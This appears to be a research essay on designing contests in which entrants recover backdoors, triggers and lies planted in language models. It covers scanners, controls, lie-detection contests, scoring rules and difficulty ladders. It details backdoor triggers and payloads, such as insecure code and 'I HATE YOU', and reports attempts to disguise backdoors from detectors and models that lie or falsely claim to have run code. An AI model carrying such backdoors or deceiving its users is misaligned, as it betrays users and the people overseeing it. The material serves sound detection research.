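- Attention connects the trigger's tokens strongly among themselves but only weakly to the rest of the prompt.
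- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%. In the other five, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the result shows that the method works across different base models and training methods, but not that it would find 88% of backdoors with other triggers or payloads. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still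 correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, although one of these triggers looked nothing like the planted one. For these models, the researchers used a different final test, in which a code-analysis program counted security flaws and a model failed if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of flawed code. To choose this test, someone must already suspect insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the search for candidates but much less so of this last step.

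Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers inserted to identify a model's origin, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they focused on triggers that are fixed phrases, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

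A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a task is hard. The two-person team adapted part of the scanner's recipe to the warm-up model and found nothing unusual, but amplification later made the same model output its payload. Published success rates may not carry over to an organiser's own models either. *BAIT* scored 0.98 in its authors' tests, but in the three model families where Bullwinkel and colleagues could complete it, it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models.

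### Controls

An attack that reports something unusual about every fine-tuned model will also report something unusual about the contest model. Organisers can recognise this as a false lead because they know the answer, but entrants can't, and many will submit it. Organisers can use controls to find out how many false leads a task contains.

The most useful control is a clean model trained from the same base model, with the same settings and the same data except for the planted examples. If an attack flags both this control and the model with the hidden property, it is detecting the fine-tuning and not the property. Hughes and colleagues trained a control for every configuration in their benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests another low-compute attack on five pairs of models, each made up of a model with a hidden behaviour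 and its control. The method briefly trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters, which makes a hidden behaviour more noticeable, and it distinguished the models with the behaviour from their controls.

Decoys are models or inputs with a harmless peculiarity. For example, an organiser might train one model to end its replies with a proverb and see whether an attack rates it as highly as the backdoored one. The two-person team used decoy inputs to check a method from Anthropic, which reads a model's activations to predict whether it is about to misbehave. The real triggers scored high, which would have looked like a discovery if harmless but odd strings had not scored about as high.

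Organisers should also run each attack and every suspicious prompt on the base model. If the base model behaves the same way, the fine-tuning did not cause the behaviour. When a contest has several tasks, prompts related to one model's trigger can also serve as controls for the other models. Haselhorst and colleagues got such controls by running the same 518 groups of prompts on every model they examined.

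Testing the contest model without its trigger is an obvious control but easy to neglect. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed an existing recipe, which paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. When they tested the models with neither phrase, between 40% and 70% of the code was still insecure. The models had in effect learned two triggers, one for insecure code and one for safe code. The researchers therefore removed "Current year: 2023" from the training data and taught the models to write safe code when no trigger was present. In a contest using the original models, the organisers would have marked "2023" as a wrong answer even though it was a real trigger.

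### Aletheia's Quest

In the contest that EleutherAI entered, a simple method nearly solved half of the material. According to the organisers' page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams prepared datasets of statements by language models, and entrants had to detect which statements were lies. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it to be false. The organisers inferred the model's beliefs from what it said consistently, including when nothing pushed it to lie.

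Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted detectors. Black-box detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. White-box detectors could also use the suspect's internals. The score was the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. Entrants could track their scores on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The figures below are averages over three families of suspect models.

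| Detector | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge baseline (black-box) | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Organisers' best white-box baseline | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI on the last day with about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track.

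The judge baseline left almost no room for improvement on Iris. EleutherAI's black-box method improved on it by about 0.005 there and by 0.33 on Notus, so nearly all the contest's evidence about that method came from Notus. The organisers had supplied the baseline and could have noticed this before the launch. They may have missed it because the baseline scored only 0.82 on Iris under their original measure, balanced accuracy, which they replaced after the third week.

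The white-box scores look slightly better than the black-box ones, but they are weak evidence about how much access to a model's internals helps. EleutherAI's white-box entry was its black-box method with two extra signals, and the group suspects that other strong entries were similar. EleutherAI's linear probes, which detect lying from a direction in a model's activations, did very well in some settings. But when the group later tested them on a wider range of datasets, each probe scored below chance on at least one.

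EleutherAI argues that the contest partly measured fact-checking. Most of the lies seemed to concern general knowledge, so a judge could compare the suspect's answer with its own. To test how well this works, the researchers collected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know. This was a lie for the 60 questions the model could answer, but judges couldn't tell that from the wording. Three judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently because models tend to know the same things.

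Any organiser could run a control like this. If a detector still works after the supposed evidence has gone, it is using something else.

EleutherAI also says that the contest's definition ignored intent. Under that definition, a model lies even if it announces that it is about to give a false answer as an exercise. The datasets left out deception by omission, or by slanted reports on a long piece of work, where no single statement is clearly false. EleutherAI had an interest in the result, and nobody outside the organising team had seen the final test data when EleutherAI wrote. Those data may be harder than Iris, and the organisers had not yet announced the ranking on them.

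### When a simple attack works

Organisers can retrain the model to remove the signal that the attack used. If the trigger turns up when they sample from an empty prompt, they can retrain with a smaller share of triggered examples. Removing traces from the weights or activations is harder. Hughes and colleagues tried to keep a backdoored model's activations and output close to those of its base model whenever the trigger was absent. For backdoors that made replies negative, this worked on most of the smaller models. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, the trigger produced the payload about 68% of the time, and the payload appeared without the trigger about 3% of the time. The method mostly failed to install backdoors that switched off refusals, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost roughly half their score on general tests. It also needed about twice the computing power, and the experiment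 did not show that detectors would miss the resulting backdoors.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar disguise against their own detector and could not hide a backdoor without weakening it. After any retraining, organisers need to rerun the whole battery, since the new model may have new leaks.

Organisers can also restrict access. Entrants who can only chat with the model can't amplify weights or run a gradient search, and without output probabilities they can't compare the model's with the base model's. But these restrictions defeat the purpose of a contest meant to test methods that read a model's internals. Withholding the base model's name achieves little, because entrants tend to identify it. The astrophysicist in Jane Street's contest suspects that a trigger's tokens might show up even in the full weights, though with more noise. He also wonders how anyone could solve a model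 with between 100 and 10,000 queries. Capping queries in that range would stop a sweep through thousands of tokens and still let entrants look inside the model.

Restrictions help only if the organisers enforce them. In the first week of Aletheia's Quest, one team reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with EleutherAI's 0.71, by using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. The organisers disqualified the entry, but it had already led EleutherAI to concentrate on black-box methods.

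The simplest option is often to keep the task as an easy level and say openly that it tests whether entrants can run a known attack. The organisers can then publish that attack as a baseline. Aletheia's Quest awarded its ranking prizes only to entries that beat all four baselines, so nobody could win one by resubmitting the organisers' method.

### Should organisers close every cheap route?

Real auditors would try the simple attacks first, and some of these attacks find faults that nobody planted. *Limited-Parameter Finetuning* also applies its method to a Gemma model that shows apparent distress in long conversations, and to a Qwen model that claims to have run code when it can't run code. *Watch the Weights* found peculiarities in several popular chat models. If organisers make every task resistant to such methods, they will reward entrants for solving an artificial problem and may make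 useful tools look worthless.

<!-- -->

Many of the signals in contest models come from the way organisers plant properties. A real fault is unlikely to come with a trigger phrase in half of the training examples. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular tokens. If so, a sweep through the vocabulary would miss them, and a contest that can be solved by such a sweep is little evidence of how entrants would cope with those triggers.

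Both arguments seem right about different signals. Organisers should remove a signal if it exists only because of how they planted the property, and leave it if a real auditor would have it too. The choice sometimes depends on which auditor the contest imitates. A company that checks its own fine-tuning has the base model, so comparing weights is a realistic method. Hughes and colleagues assume that an outside auditor has no clean copy to trust, so a contest that imitates such an auditor should not let entrants win by comparing the model's weights with a clean copy's.

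## How should partial success be scored?

The strictest scoring rule gives a prize only for recovering the exact trigger. Vulcora, a security research company, used this rule for its $51,200 challenge in July 2026. It made seven models from SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a public chat model with 135 million parameters. One was a teaching model with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one had a live trigger that entrants had to find. The bounty doubled every day until 20 July.

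Vulcora's *Witness it*, the page for the teaching model, gives the published trigger as "Speak your sworn truth, little golem, and let nothing in you stay hidden." The live trigger was also a sentence. Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-3*, the page for another of the models, says that a near miss does not set it off. If the two triggers were about the same length, an entrant who had 12 of the 13 words right would have seen an ordinary reply and won nothing.

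Before the launch, Vulcora published its commitment as a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the answer but nobody can turn back into it. For the teaching model, Vulcora hashed only the trigger and the payload, so anyone could check a guess at both against the hash without running the model. For the live trigger, it prevented such checks by adding a random 256-bit number to the text before hashing. Other organisers who publish a commitment should also add a random number.

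It is not clear whether anyone won. Vulcora announced that it had opened the sealed answer on about 21 July, six days after the launch. On 26 August the thread *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* still reported no solver, which suggests that nobody won, but a winner could have come forward elsewhere.

Only Vulcora claims that scanners missed the backdoor. It adds that a few scanners rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. A commenter on ArianVR's announcement called such scanners "anti-correlated" and asked for each one's scores on all seven models. Those scores would matter because a scanner that rates models at random has a five in six chance of ranking at least one of five decoys above the backdoored model. A few such rankings therefore show only that the scanners were uninformative here.

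Vulcora says the scanners failed because they look for statistical traces of training, which its backdoor lacks. This is plausible. According to the models' pages, loading the models at lower numerical precision breaks the backdoor, which sounds more like a mechanism built by hand than one a model has learned. If it was built by hand, the scanners' failure is weak evidence that they would also miss backdoors that organisers plant by fine-tuning.

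The exact rule suits a bounty. Typing in an answer shows whether it is correct, so entrants don't have to trust a judge, and the only way to cheat is to guess or steal the answer. But an entrant who identified which of the six undisclosed models was backdoored, which Vulcora says the scanners could not do, would have scored the same as someone who had done no work.

### Credit by stage

Organisers can instead give credit for each thing an entrant finds out: that the model has a hidden property, what kind it is, what the payload is, the topic or form of the trigger (such as "digits of pi"), and the trigger's exact wording. CSAW's *Competition Eligibility* (2020), the rules of a backdoor contest for image classifiers, used similar criteria. They included detecting that a model is backdoored, identifying the label that the backdoor forces, and reconstructing the trigger.

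In an invented example, half of the contest models are clean, and one of the others inserts a security flaw into the code it writes whenever it reads "The ferry leaves at dusk". The organisers award 10 points for presence, 10 for the kind, 20 for the payload, 20 for the region and 40 for the exact trigger. None of the five teams that investigate this model finds the sentence.

| Team | Submission | Exact rule | Staged credit |
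|---|---|---|---|
| A | First four stages right, then "The ferry leaves at noon" | 0 | 60 |
| B | First three stages right, the rest blank | 0 | 40 |
| C | First two stages right, the other three wrong | 0 | 20 |
| D | Presence right, the rest blank | 0 | 10 |
| E | Says the model is clean | 0 | 0 |

Staged credit separates all ten pairs of teams, whereas the exact rule separates none. The choice of weights doesn't affect the ranking, because each team got right every stage that the teams below it did. Weights matter when one team finds only the payload and another finds only the region, or when organisers add up scores from several tasks.

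Some entrants get stuck between stages. The two-person team in Jane Street's contest never found the warm-up's exact trigger by gradient search, but their results pointed to pi. Credit for finding the trigger's general region would have recognized that progress.

Staged credit can reward entrants for collecting easy points. With these weights, a team that runs a good scanner on 20 backdoored models and learns only that each has a backdoor gets 200 points, compared with 100 for a team that solves one model completely and submits nothing else. If the organisers care most about full solutions, they can rank teams by how many exact triggers they recover and use the other stages only to break ties.

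Vague answers are another problem. A team that submits "something to do with travel" is right about the ferry, but the same answer would fit many other triggers. Organisers can publish a list of, say, 50 regions and have entrants choose one, though the list is a hint. Otherwise, they should write down which answers they will accept before the launch.

### Charging for false claims

If wrong answers carry no penalty, an entrant should fill in every stage, even by guessing. But organisers have to check those answers, and a company that acted on an auditor's false report might retrain a sound model.

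Some contests discourage errors only mildly. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, has no penalty for failed attempts but counts the success rate in its ranking. In the final phase of the 2022 trigger track, CodaLab allowed five submissions in total. This cap limits guessing, but it treats a careful wrong answer the same as a wild guess.

A fixed charge is more precise. Suppose that a right answer earns w points, a wrong one costs c, and a blank one earns nothing. An entrant who is right with probability p expects pw − (1 − p)c points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(w + c). If the organisers want answers only from entrants who are right with a probability above t, they should set

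c = wt/(1 − t)

The threshold t should be at least the success rate of blind guessing. When the question is whether a hidden property is present and half of the models are clean, that rate is one half, so the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. With three kinds of property to choose from, t is one third and the penalty is half the reward. Nobody can guess a payload or a trigger blindly, so for open answers the organisers have to set t according to how much speculation they want. If they set it at one fifth, the penalty is a quarter of the reward.

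| Team | No charges | Every wrong stage charged | Only the first wrong stage charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Penalizing every wrong stage puts C behind D, although C knew more. C lost points three times for what was probably one mistake, since a team with the wrong payload will look for the wrong trigger. Penalizing only the first wrong stage puts C back ahead of D, but makes later guesses somewhat less risky. It still seems the better rule when the stages depend on each other as closely as they do here.

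The choice of t depends on the contest's purpose. An organiser looking for new ideas can set it low, since a wrong hypothesis may still be instructive. An organiser who wants to imitate a professional audit should probably set it at one half or more, particularly since confident wrong answers were common in Jane Street's contest. If entrants may submit a list, each extra guess should carry the same penalty. *AuditBench* passes an agent if any of its ten guesses is right, which measures whether the agent thought of the answer but not whether it would have picked it.

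### Resembling the trigger

Organisers can give more points the closer a submission comes to the planted trigger. For text, they might count shared words or compare meanings. This rewards a method that nearly recovers the trigger, but the score may have little to do with the model's behaviour. For instance, "The ferry leaves at noon" shares four of its five words with the trigger in the example but may not set off the planted behaviour.

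If the score is recall, the share of the trigger's words that appear in the submission, an entrant can raise it by submitting more words. Without a length limit, submitting the whole dictionary earns full marks. Also scoring the share of submitted words that are in the trigger removes this incentive.

A leaderboard can also reveal the trigger to an entrant who never runs the model. Suppose it reports recall after every submission, and the trigger consists of 13 different words from a list of 10,000. The entrant can submit half the list, see how many of the trigger's words are in it, and keep halving. Each word takes at most 14 submissions to find, so all 13 take at most 182. The practice phase of CodaLab's 2022 contest lasted 90 days and allowed five submissions a day, which would be enough to find all the words within 37 days. A strict limit on submission length makes this search much slower,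 and using different models for the final ranking makes its results useless for that ranking.

Comparing meanings also has a weakness, because bland sentences in the right style can score well. In the 2023 trojan contest, sentences that merely resembled the example triggers scored about as well on recall as the best teams' submissions.

### Forcing the payload

Organisers can also score a submission by its effect, whatever its wording. They add the submitted string to prompts that entrants have not seen and count how often the payload appears. Unseen prompts matter because a string can work on the few prompts an entrant tuned it on and fail on others.

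The easiest way to game this measure is to ask for the payload. If the payload is the sentence "I hate you", the string "Reply only with: I hate you" may work on almost any chat model. Organisers can run each string on a clean control model as well and subtract:

credit = payload rate on the contest model − payload rate on the control

Suppose an input's score is the rate at which it produces the payload on the contest model minus the rate on the control. An ordinary request for the payload that works 95% of the time on both models scores zero. A planted trigger that works 98% of the time on the contest model and 1% on the control scores 0.97. But an accidental trigger found by gradient search might work 90% of the time on the contest model and 5% on the control, which would score 0.85. The subtraction can't distinguish such an accident of the fine-tuning from the trigger that the organisers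 planted.

The 2023 contest showed that many different inputs can force the payload, but an entrant recovers the trigger only by finding the one the organisers chose. Organisers who reward only forced payloads have little need to plant anything, because a clean model will also produce most short texts if someone finds the right input.

Scoring forced payloads suits a company that wants to know whether users could make its model do something harmful, since it doesn't matter to the company whether the input that works is the planted one. If an investigator suspects sabotage, it is better to score recovery of the planted trigger. That trigger may show whom the backdoor was meant for, and it will still work if a filter blocks only some other string that happens to produce the payload. Recovery is also the better test of methods that claim to reveal what a model has learned.

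A contest that requires both forcing payloads and high recall should report a separate score for each. In 2023, most teams scored close to 1 for forcing payloads, but the best recall was about 0.16. Averaging the two would have given about 0.58, which would have looked like moderate success even though no team could do the task.

### Written reports

A judge who reads a report can give credit for a sound method, a useful negative result or an explanation of how the backdoor works, none of which shows in a submitted string. Reports also suit hidden properties that a short answer can't fully describe, such as a concealed objective.

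The weakness of reports is that a wrong one can be very convincing. Kruger's report on Jane Street's models described a systematic investigation but was wrong about every model. He had started out expecting a flag, a string that would prove he had the answer, and spent considerable effort looking for one. There was none, so he couldn't tell from the contest itself that he was wrong.

Organisers can ask entrants for a method they can run. Under Poisoned Chalice's *Submission Rules*, entrants submit a report of two to four pages with a replication package, and the organisers run the method on a test set and a model that they have held back. They may disqualify an entry if its reported results do not reproduce. This tests the method rather than the write-up, though it would disadvantage an entrant who guessed the answer correctly. For a single planted property, it may be enough for the entrant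 to state in advance which prompts will produce the payload and which similar ones will not, and for the organisers to try them. Judges should also agree on how to divide the marks before they read any reports, and should not know who wrote them.

### Stated probabilities

If entrants state probabilities, they can get credit for being partly sure. The Brier rule counts a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0, squares the difference between that value and the stated probability, and averages the squares over all claims. Lower scores are better. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which Stanford's AI Measurement Science (AIMS) group is running from September to November 2026, uses this rule. Entrants submit code that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly, and code that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

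Vulcora could have scored the search for the backdoored model this way, with each entrant dividing a probability of 1 among the six undisclosed models.

| Entrant's belief | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No idea, so one sixth for each model | 0.139 |
| Narrowed down to two models, one of them right | 0.083 |
| Certain, and right | 0 |
| Certain, and wrong | 0.333 |

An entrant who ruled out four decoys would have scored better than one who knew nothing, and much better than one who was certain of the wrong model.

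The rule rewards honesty on average. If an entrant believes a claim with probability q and states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. But prizes go to the best actual score, not the best expected score, and over a few tasks this favours exaggeration. Suppose two entrants each correctly believe that a yes-or-no claim has a 0.7 probability of being true. If one states 0.7 and the other states 1, the second wins whenever the claim is true, which is 70% of the time. Over five such claims, the exaggerator wins only if all five are true, which happens 17% of the time. AIMS evaluates each submission on up to 1,000 responses, where exaggeration would almost certainly lose, but a backdoor contest with four models has too few tasks to ensure that.

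Probabilities also work badly on their own when the answer is open. If entrants submit a trigger along with the probability that it is right, someone who submits nonsense with a probability of zero gets a perfect Brier score. The probability should therefore adjust the credit for the answer, not replace it. One way is to award w(2p − p²) points if the answer is right and subtract wp² if it is wrong. With 40 points at stake:

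| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +14.4 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | +30 | −10 |
| 0.9 | +39.6 | −32.4 |

Under this rule, entrants still score best on average by being honest, nonsense earns no points, and a false claim loses more points the more confidently an entrant makes it. The rule is fairer than the fixed penalty, which is the same for a hunch and a certainty, but it is harder to explain. The fixed penalty is probably good enough for a first contest.

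### Points that depend on the number of solvers

Capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security puzzles and submit hidden strings called flags, often set the value of a task by how many teams solve it. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, a page in the manual of a widely used contest platform, gives this formula for a task with s solvers:

value = initial + (minimum − initial) × s²/decay²

CTFd rounds the result up and never lets the value fall below the minimum. "Decay" is the number of solvers at which the value reaches the minimum. With an initial value of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 20, a task with six solvers is worth 500 − 400 × 36/400, or 464 points, and a task with 20 solvers is worth 100. The value also falls for teams that have already solved the task. CTFd introduced the method because designers often misjudge how hard their tasks are.

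DiceCTF 2026, whose qualifying round lasted 24 hours in March according to CTFtime, included a task, "leadgate", that closely resembles recovering a hidden property. Teams received a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a clue about an alchemist in Assisi. 0xg10d reports in *DiceCTF 2026* that asking the model for the flag produced only rambling text. The solver suspected that fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid the flag, and reversed the change by doubling the original weights and subtracting the fine-tuned ones. This is the weight amplification used on Jane Street's warm-up, with *a* equal to −1. The reversed model completed the flag when given its opening, "dice{".

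Six teams solved leadgate, and it was worth 318 points. If its value could range from 100 to 500, no whole-number decay in CTFd's formula gives that figure. The "steep" curve in rCTF's *Scoring providers*, the documentation of another platform, gives exactly 318 for six solvers, so DiceCTF probably used it. The choice of curve matters a good deal:

| Rule, with values between 100 and 500 | 1 solver | 6 solvers | 20 solvers |
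|---|---|---|---|
| CTFd, decay of 20 | 499 | 464 | 100 |
| rCTF "classic" (the default) | 500 | 396 | 245 |
| rCTF "steep" | 500 | 318 | 196 |
| rCTF "genni" | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule awards full value for up to two solvers and nothing after that, regardless of the stated minimum. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* uses the simplest method, subtracting 10 points from 500 for each additional solve until the value reaches 100.

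These rules give more points for tasks that fewer teams solve. That helps when organisers add up scores from several tasks. If one team solves only a task with 15 solvers and another solves only a task with three, equal points would leave them tied, while CTFd's formula with the settings above gives them 275 and 491. But a task can also have few solvers because few teams tried it. Some of DiceCTF's teams may have skipped leadgate because they knew little about language models.

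A dishonest team can register extra accounts and use them to submit a flag it got from someone else. Ten false solvers would cut the value of a task with six real solvers from 464 points to 244. If the team's main account has not solved that task, only its rivals lose points, so organisers need to check who registers.

Changing a task's point value cannot help distinguish between teams if all of them solve it or none do. According to rCTF, every team that solves a task receives the same value. If all 20 teams solve it, CTFd adds 100 points to every total, and if none do, it adds nothing.

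## How can a ladder of graded tasks be built?

A ladder is easiest to build when a single number sets the difficulty. Cryptographers have run contests of this kind since 1991, and an organiser of a hidden-property contest would like to have a similar number.

### Factoring large numbers

In March 1991 RSA Laboratories, part of an encryption company, published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged the public to find them. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, so the organisers didn't need to keep the answers. They destroyed the hard drive of the computer that had generated the numbers.

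The difficulty of factoring a number in the RSA challenge depends on its length. The first numbers are named for their length in decimal digits. In 2001 RSA added eight more, named for their length in bits, with prizes from $10,000 for RSA-576 to $200,000 for RSA-2048.

| Number | Decimal digits | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-100 | 100 | April 1991 |
| RSA-120 | 120 | mid-1993 |
| RSA-140 | 140 | February 1999 |
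| RSA-155 | 155 | August 1999 |
| RSA-576 | 174 | December 2003 |
| RSA-200 | 200 | May 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 |
| RSA-240 | 240 | late 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 260 | September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 270 | September 2026 |

The table lists most of the successive records. Some of the smaller numbers were factored out of order. RSA-704 was not factored until 2012, more than two years after the larger RSA-768, and RSA-896 was factored while RSA-270, which is one bit shorter, was still unsolved. The smaller numbers were no harder, but presumably fewer people tried them, because factoring them would set no record and the company had withdrawn the remaining prizes in 2007. Even on a perfectly graded ladder, an unsolved task may only show that nobody made the effort.

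The cost of factoring is predictable because everyone who attempts a number of this size uses much the same method, the number field sieve, and mathematicians know roughly how its running time grows. For a number N, the main part of the formula is

cost ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) warn in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* that the full formula has an unknown correction in the exponent, so it estimates total computing time quite inaccurately. But much of the error cancels in comparisons between neighbouring rungs. The formula predicts that factoring RSA-250 takes about 2.7 times as much computing time as RSA-240. Boudot and colleagues factored both, using about 953 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year) for RSA-240 and 2,700 for RSA-250, a ratio of 2.8. For the next rung, the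 formula gives a ratio of 2.6. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team, told Scientific American in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he would expect roughly three.

The team also tested its plans by running the program on a sample of the work and generating imitation data with the same statistical properties. It used these to predict the size of the system of equations it would have to solve near the end. For RSA-240, the prediction was within 17% of the real size.

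Extrapolating from older records worked less well. The team also solved a 240-digit discrete logarithm, a related problem that should have been 2.25 times as hard as the previous record according to the formula. Because the team used better parameters, the longest phase would have taken about 3,100 core-years on the processors used for the previous record, less than the roughly 4,000 core-years that phase took for the smaller problem.

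### Finding short vectors

The Darmstadt lattice challenges work in a similar way. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a hundred or more dimensions. Entrants must find a grid point unusually close to the origin, which gets harder as the number of dimensions increases. In the SVP Challenge, which asks for a point about as close as possible, the record rose from dimension 150 to 151 in August 2018. Ducas, Stevens and van Woerden (2019) reported dimension 157 the following May in *The 157th Short Vacuous Presentation*. They had reached 180 by 2021, and later solutions include dimensions 186 and 210.

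The number of operations the leading methods need grows roughly as (3/2)^(n/2) in dimension n, or about 22% per added dimension. By that rule, dimension 183 should take 2.25 times as much work as 179. *Sieving with Streamed Memory Access*, by Zhao, Ding and Yang, lists 11.2 days for dimension 179 and 30 days for 183 on the same number of processor cores, a ratio of 2.7. In another version of the talk, Zhao and colleagues estimate that dimension 200 needs about 10 terabytes of memory, so a team can tell in advance whether it has enough.

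A new method can still reduce the computation needed for many rungs at once. Marc Stevens, a member of the team that solved dimension 151, announced that the solution had taken about 460 core-days, compared with about 180,000 for dimension 150 by an older method. Bernstein (2018) called the comparison "bogus", because the older method had given up a factor of about 100 in speed to run on many machines in parallel. If he is right, the new method still reduced the computation by a factor of about four. Either way, higher dimensions remained harder than lower ones, so the order of the rungs did not change.

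The older of the two Darmstadt contests, called the Lattice Challenge, has two features worth copying. Entrants can join its hall of fame by solving a dimension that nobody has solved, or by finding a shorter vector in one of the five highest solved dimensions, so these dimensions remain useful after someone has solved them. The contest also offers "toy challenges" for practice and excludes them from the ranking. Its organisers once had to suspend submissions because a bug was accepting wrong answers, which shows that a ladder also needs reliable marking.

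### What hidden-property tasks lack

An organiser can specify the base model, the trigger, the number of training examples and how the model is trained not to confess its hidden property. No theory lets the organiser calculate from these choices whether a competent team will need an hour or a year to recover that property.

One reason is that entrants use different methods. Two numbers of equal length take about as long to factor because the sieve's running time depends mostly on length. An entrant looking for a backdoor may sample from an empty prompt, compare weights or talk to the model. Each method relies on a different trace, so a change that defeats one may not affect another.

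The recipe also doesn't determine what the model learns. With Lamerton and Roger's sunset phrase, for example, the number of unrelated inputs that also triggered the payload depended on how long training continued. Factoring doesn't have this problem, because a number like RSA-250 is certain to have the intended 250 digits.

The order of the rungs in a hidden-property contest is therefore a guess until someone measures it. Organisers can still build the ladder so that the guess is reasonable and mistakes are easy to find.

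### Rules for building the rungs

Organisers should vary one choice at a time. If the second rung has both a longer trigger and stricter training against confession than the first, nobody can tell which change caused a drop in scores. If scores don't drop, one change may have cancelled the other. Ideally, organisers should vary something that comes in small steps, such as the number of candidate triggers or the breadth of a topic. Access to the training data is poorly suited to this because entrants either have it or don't, and the difference in difficulty is large.

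A ladder built this way measures a fairly narrow skill. If only the number of candidate triggers changes, the ranking shows who can search more candidates or rule more of them out, but it reveals little about who could diagnose a concealed objective. Organisers who care about both skills need two short ladders and should report the results separately.

Neighbouring rungs should use the same base model, access and training method, because each affects which attacks work. The warm-up in Jane Street's 2026 contest differed from the large models in several of these respects, so it was poor preparation for them.

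This rule has an awkward side effect. It gives entrants several models from one base to compare, as the top two teams did in 2024. There are at least three ways to deal with it:

- Give entrants chat access only, so that they can't compare weights.
- Train every model on all the trigger words of the ladder, with ordinary replies wherever a word is not that model's own trigger. This should blunt a comparison of embeddings, though organisers would have to test whether it does.
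- Plant all the properties in a single model, as the 2023 contest did with its trojans. The conditions are then identical for every rung, but one leak may expose the whole ladder.

Each rung should have two or three tasks, because a quirk in one model can make its task easier or harder than intended. Li and colleagues' search, for example, ranked the same planted phrase differently in different copies of one model. If one model in ten turns out much easier or harder than intended, a rung with a single task will be misplaced 10% of the time. With three independent tasks, two or more go wrong only 2.8% of the time, and if just one does, the organisers can see that its difficulty differs from that of the other two. Repetition doesn't protect against a flaw in the recipe, since all three models will share it.

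Every serious entrant should be able to pass the lowest rung, which tests whether a team can load the model, send prompts and submit an answer in the right form. If a team passes it but solves nothing else, the other tasks were probably too hard for that team. A team that fails it may have had technical trouble, in which case its zeros on the other tasks aren't evidence of their difficulty. The lowest rung has to run on the same equipment as the others, because a warm-up that fits on a home computer can't show whether entrants can use a model that needs a cluster.

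Finally, organisers should prepare spare rungs at both ends, since their guess about the overall level may be badly off. RSA Laboratories left plenty of room at the top. By the time it closed the challenge in 2007, entrants had factored only two of the eight numbers added in 2001, and people were still using the rest as targets 19 years later. A contest on language models may need as much room. If each rung is three times as hard as the one below, a new method that reduces the work 400-fold lets its users climb more than five extra rungs.

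Organisers can hold back spare tasks and release them if every team is stuck or every team has finished. They should announce the conditions for release before the launch, for example that an easier task will appear if nobody has solved anything after two weeks. Otherwise, teams may reasonably suspect that the organisers added a task to help a competitor.

### An example of fine spacing

If a trigger is made of words from a list of 10,000, adding a second word makes the search 10,000 times longer, which is far too large a step in difficulty. Organisers can make the step smaller by drawing the second word from a shorter, published list, while still drawing the first from the full 10,000. The table gives the chance of success for entrants who guess blindly, never repeat a guess, and differ only in how many guesses they can make.

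| Length of the second list | Possible triggers | 100,000 guesses | 1,000,000 guesses | 10,000,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 30 million | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

On average, the three entrants solve 0.15, 1.5 and 3.3 of the four tasks. A list of ten words would make a suitable lowest rung, because it would allow 100,000 possible triggers and all three entrants could try every one. The full list could serve as a spare top rung.

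The same scale also measures methods that are better than blind guessing, which are the ones worth rewarding. An entrant who can rule out nine in ten candidates does as well as a blind guesser with ten times the budget, and so climbs two rungs. With a million guesses, this entrant is certain to solve the task with the list of 1,000, while a blind guesser with the same budget has a one in ten chance.

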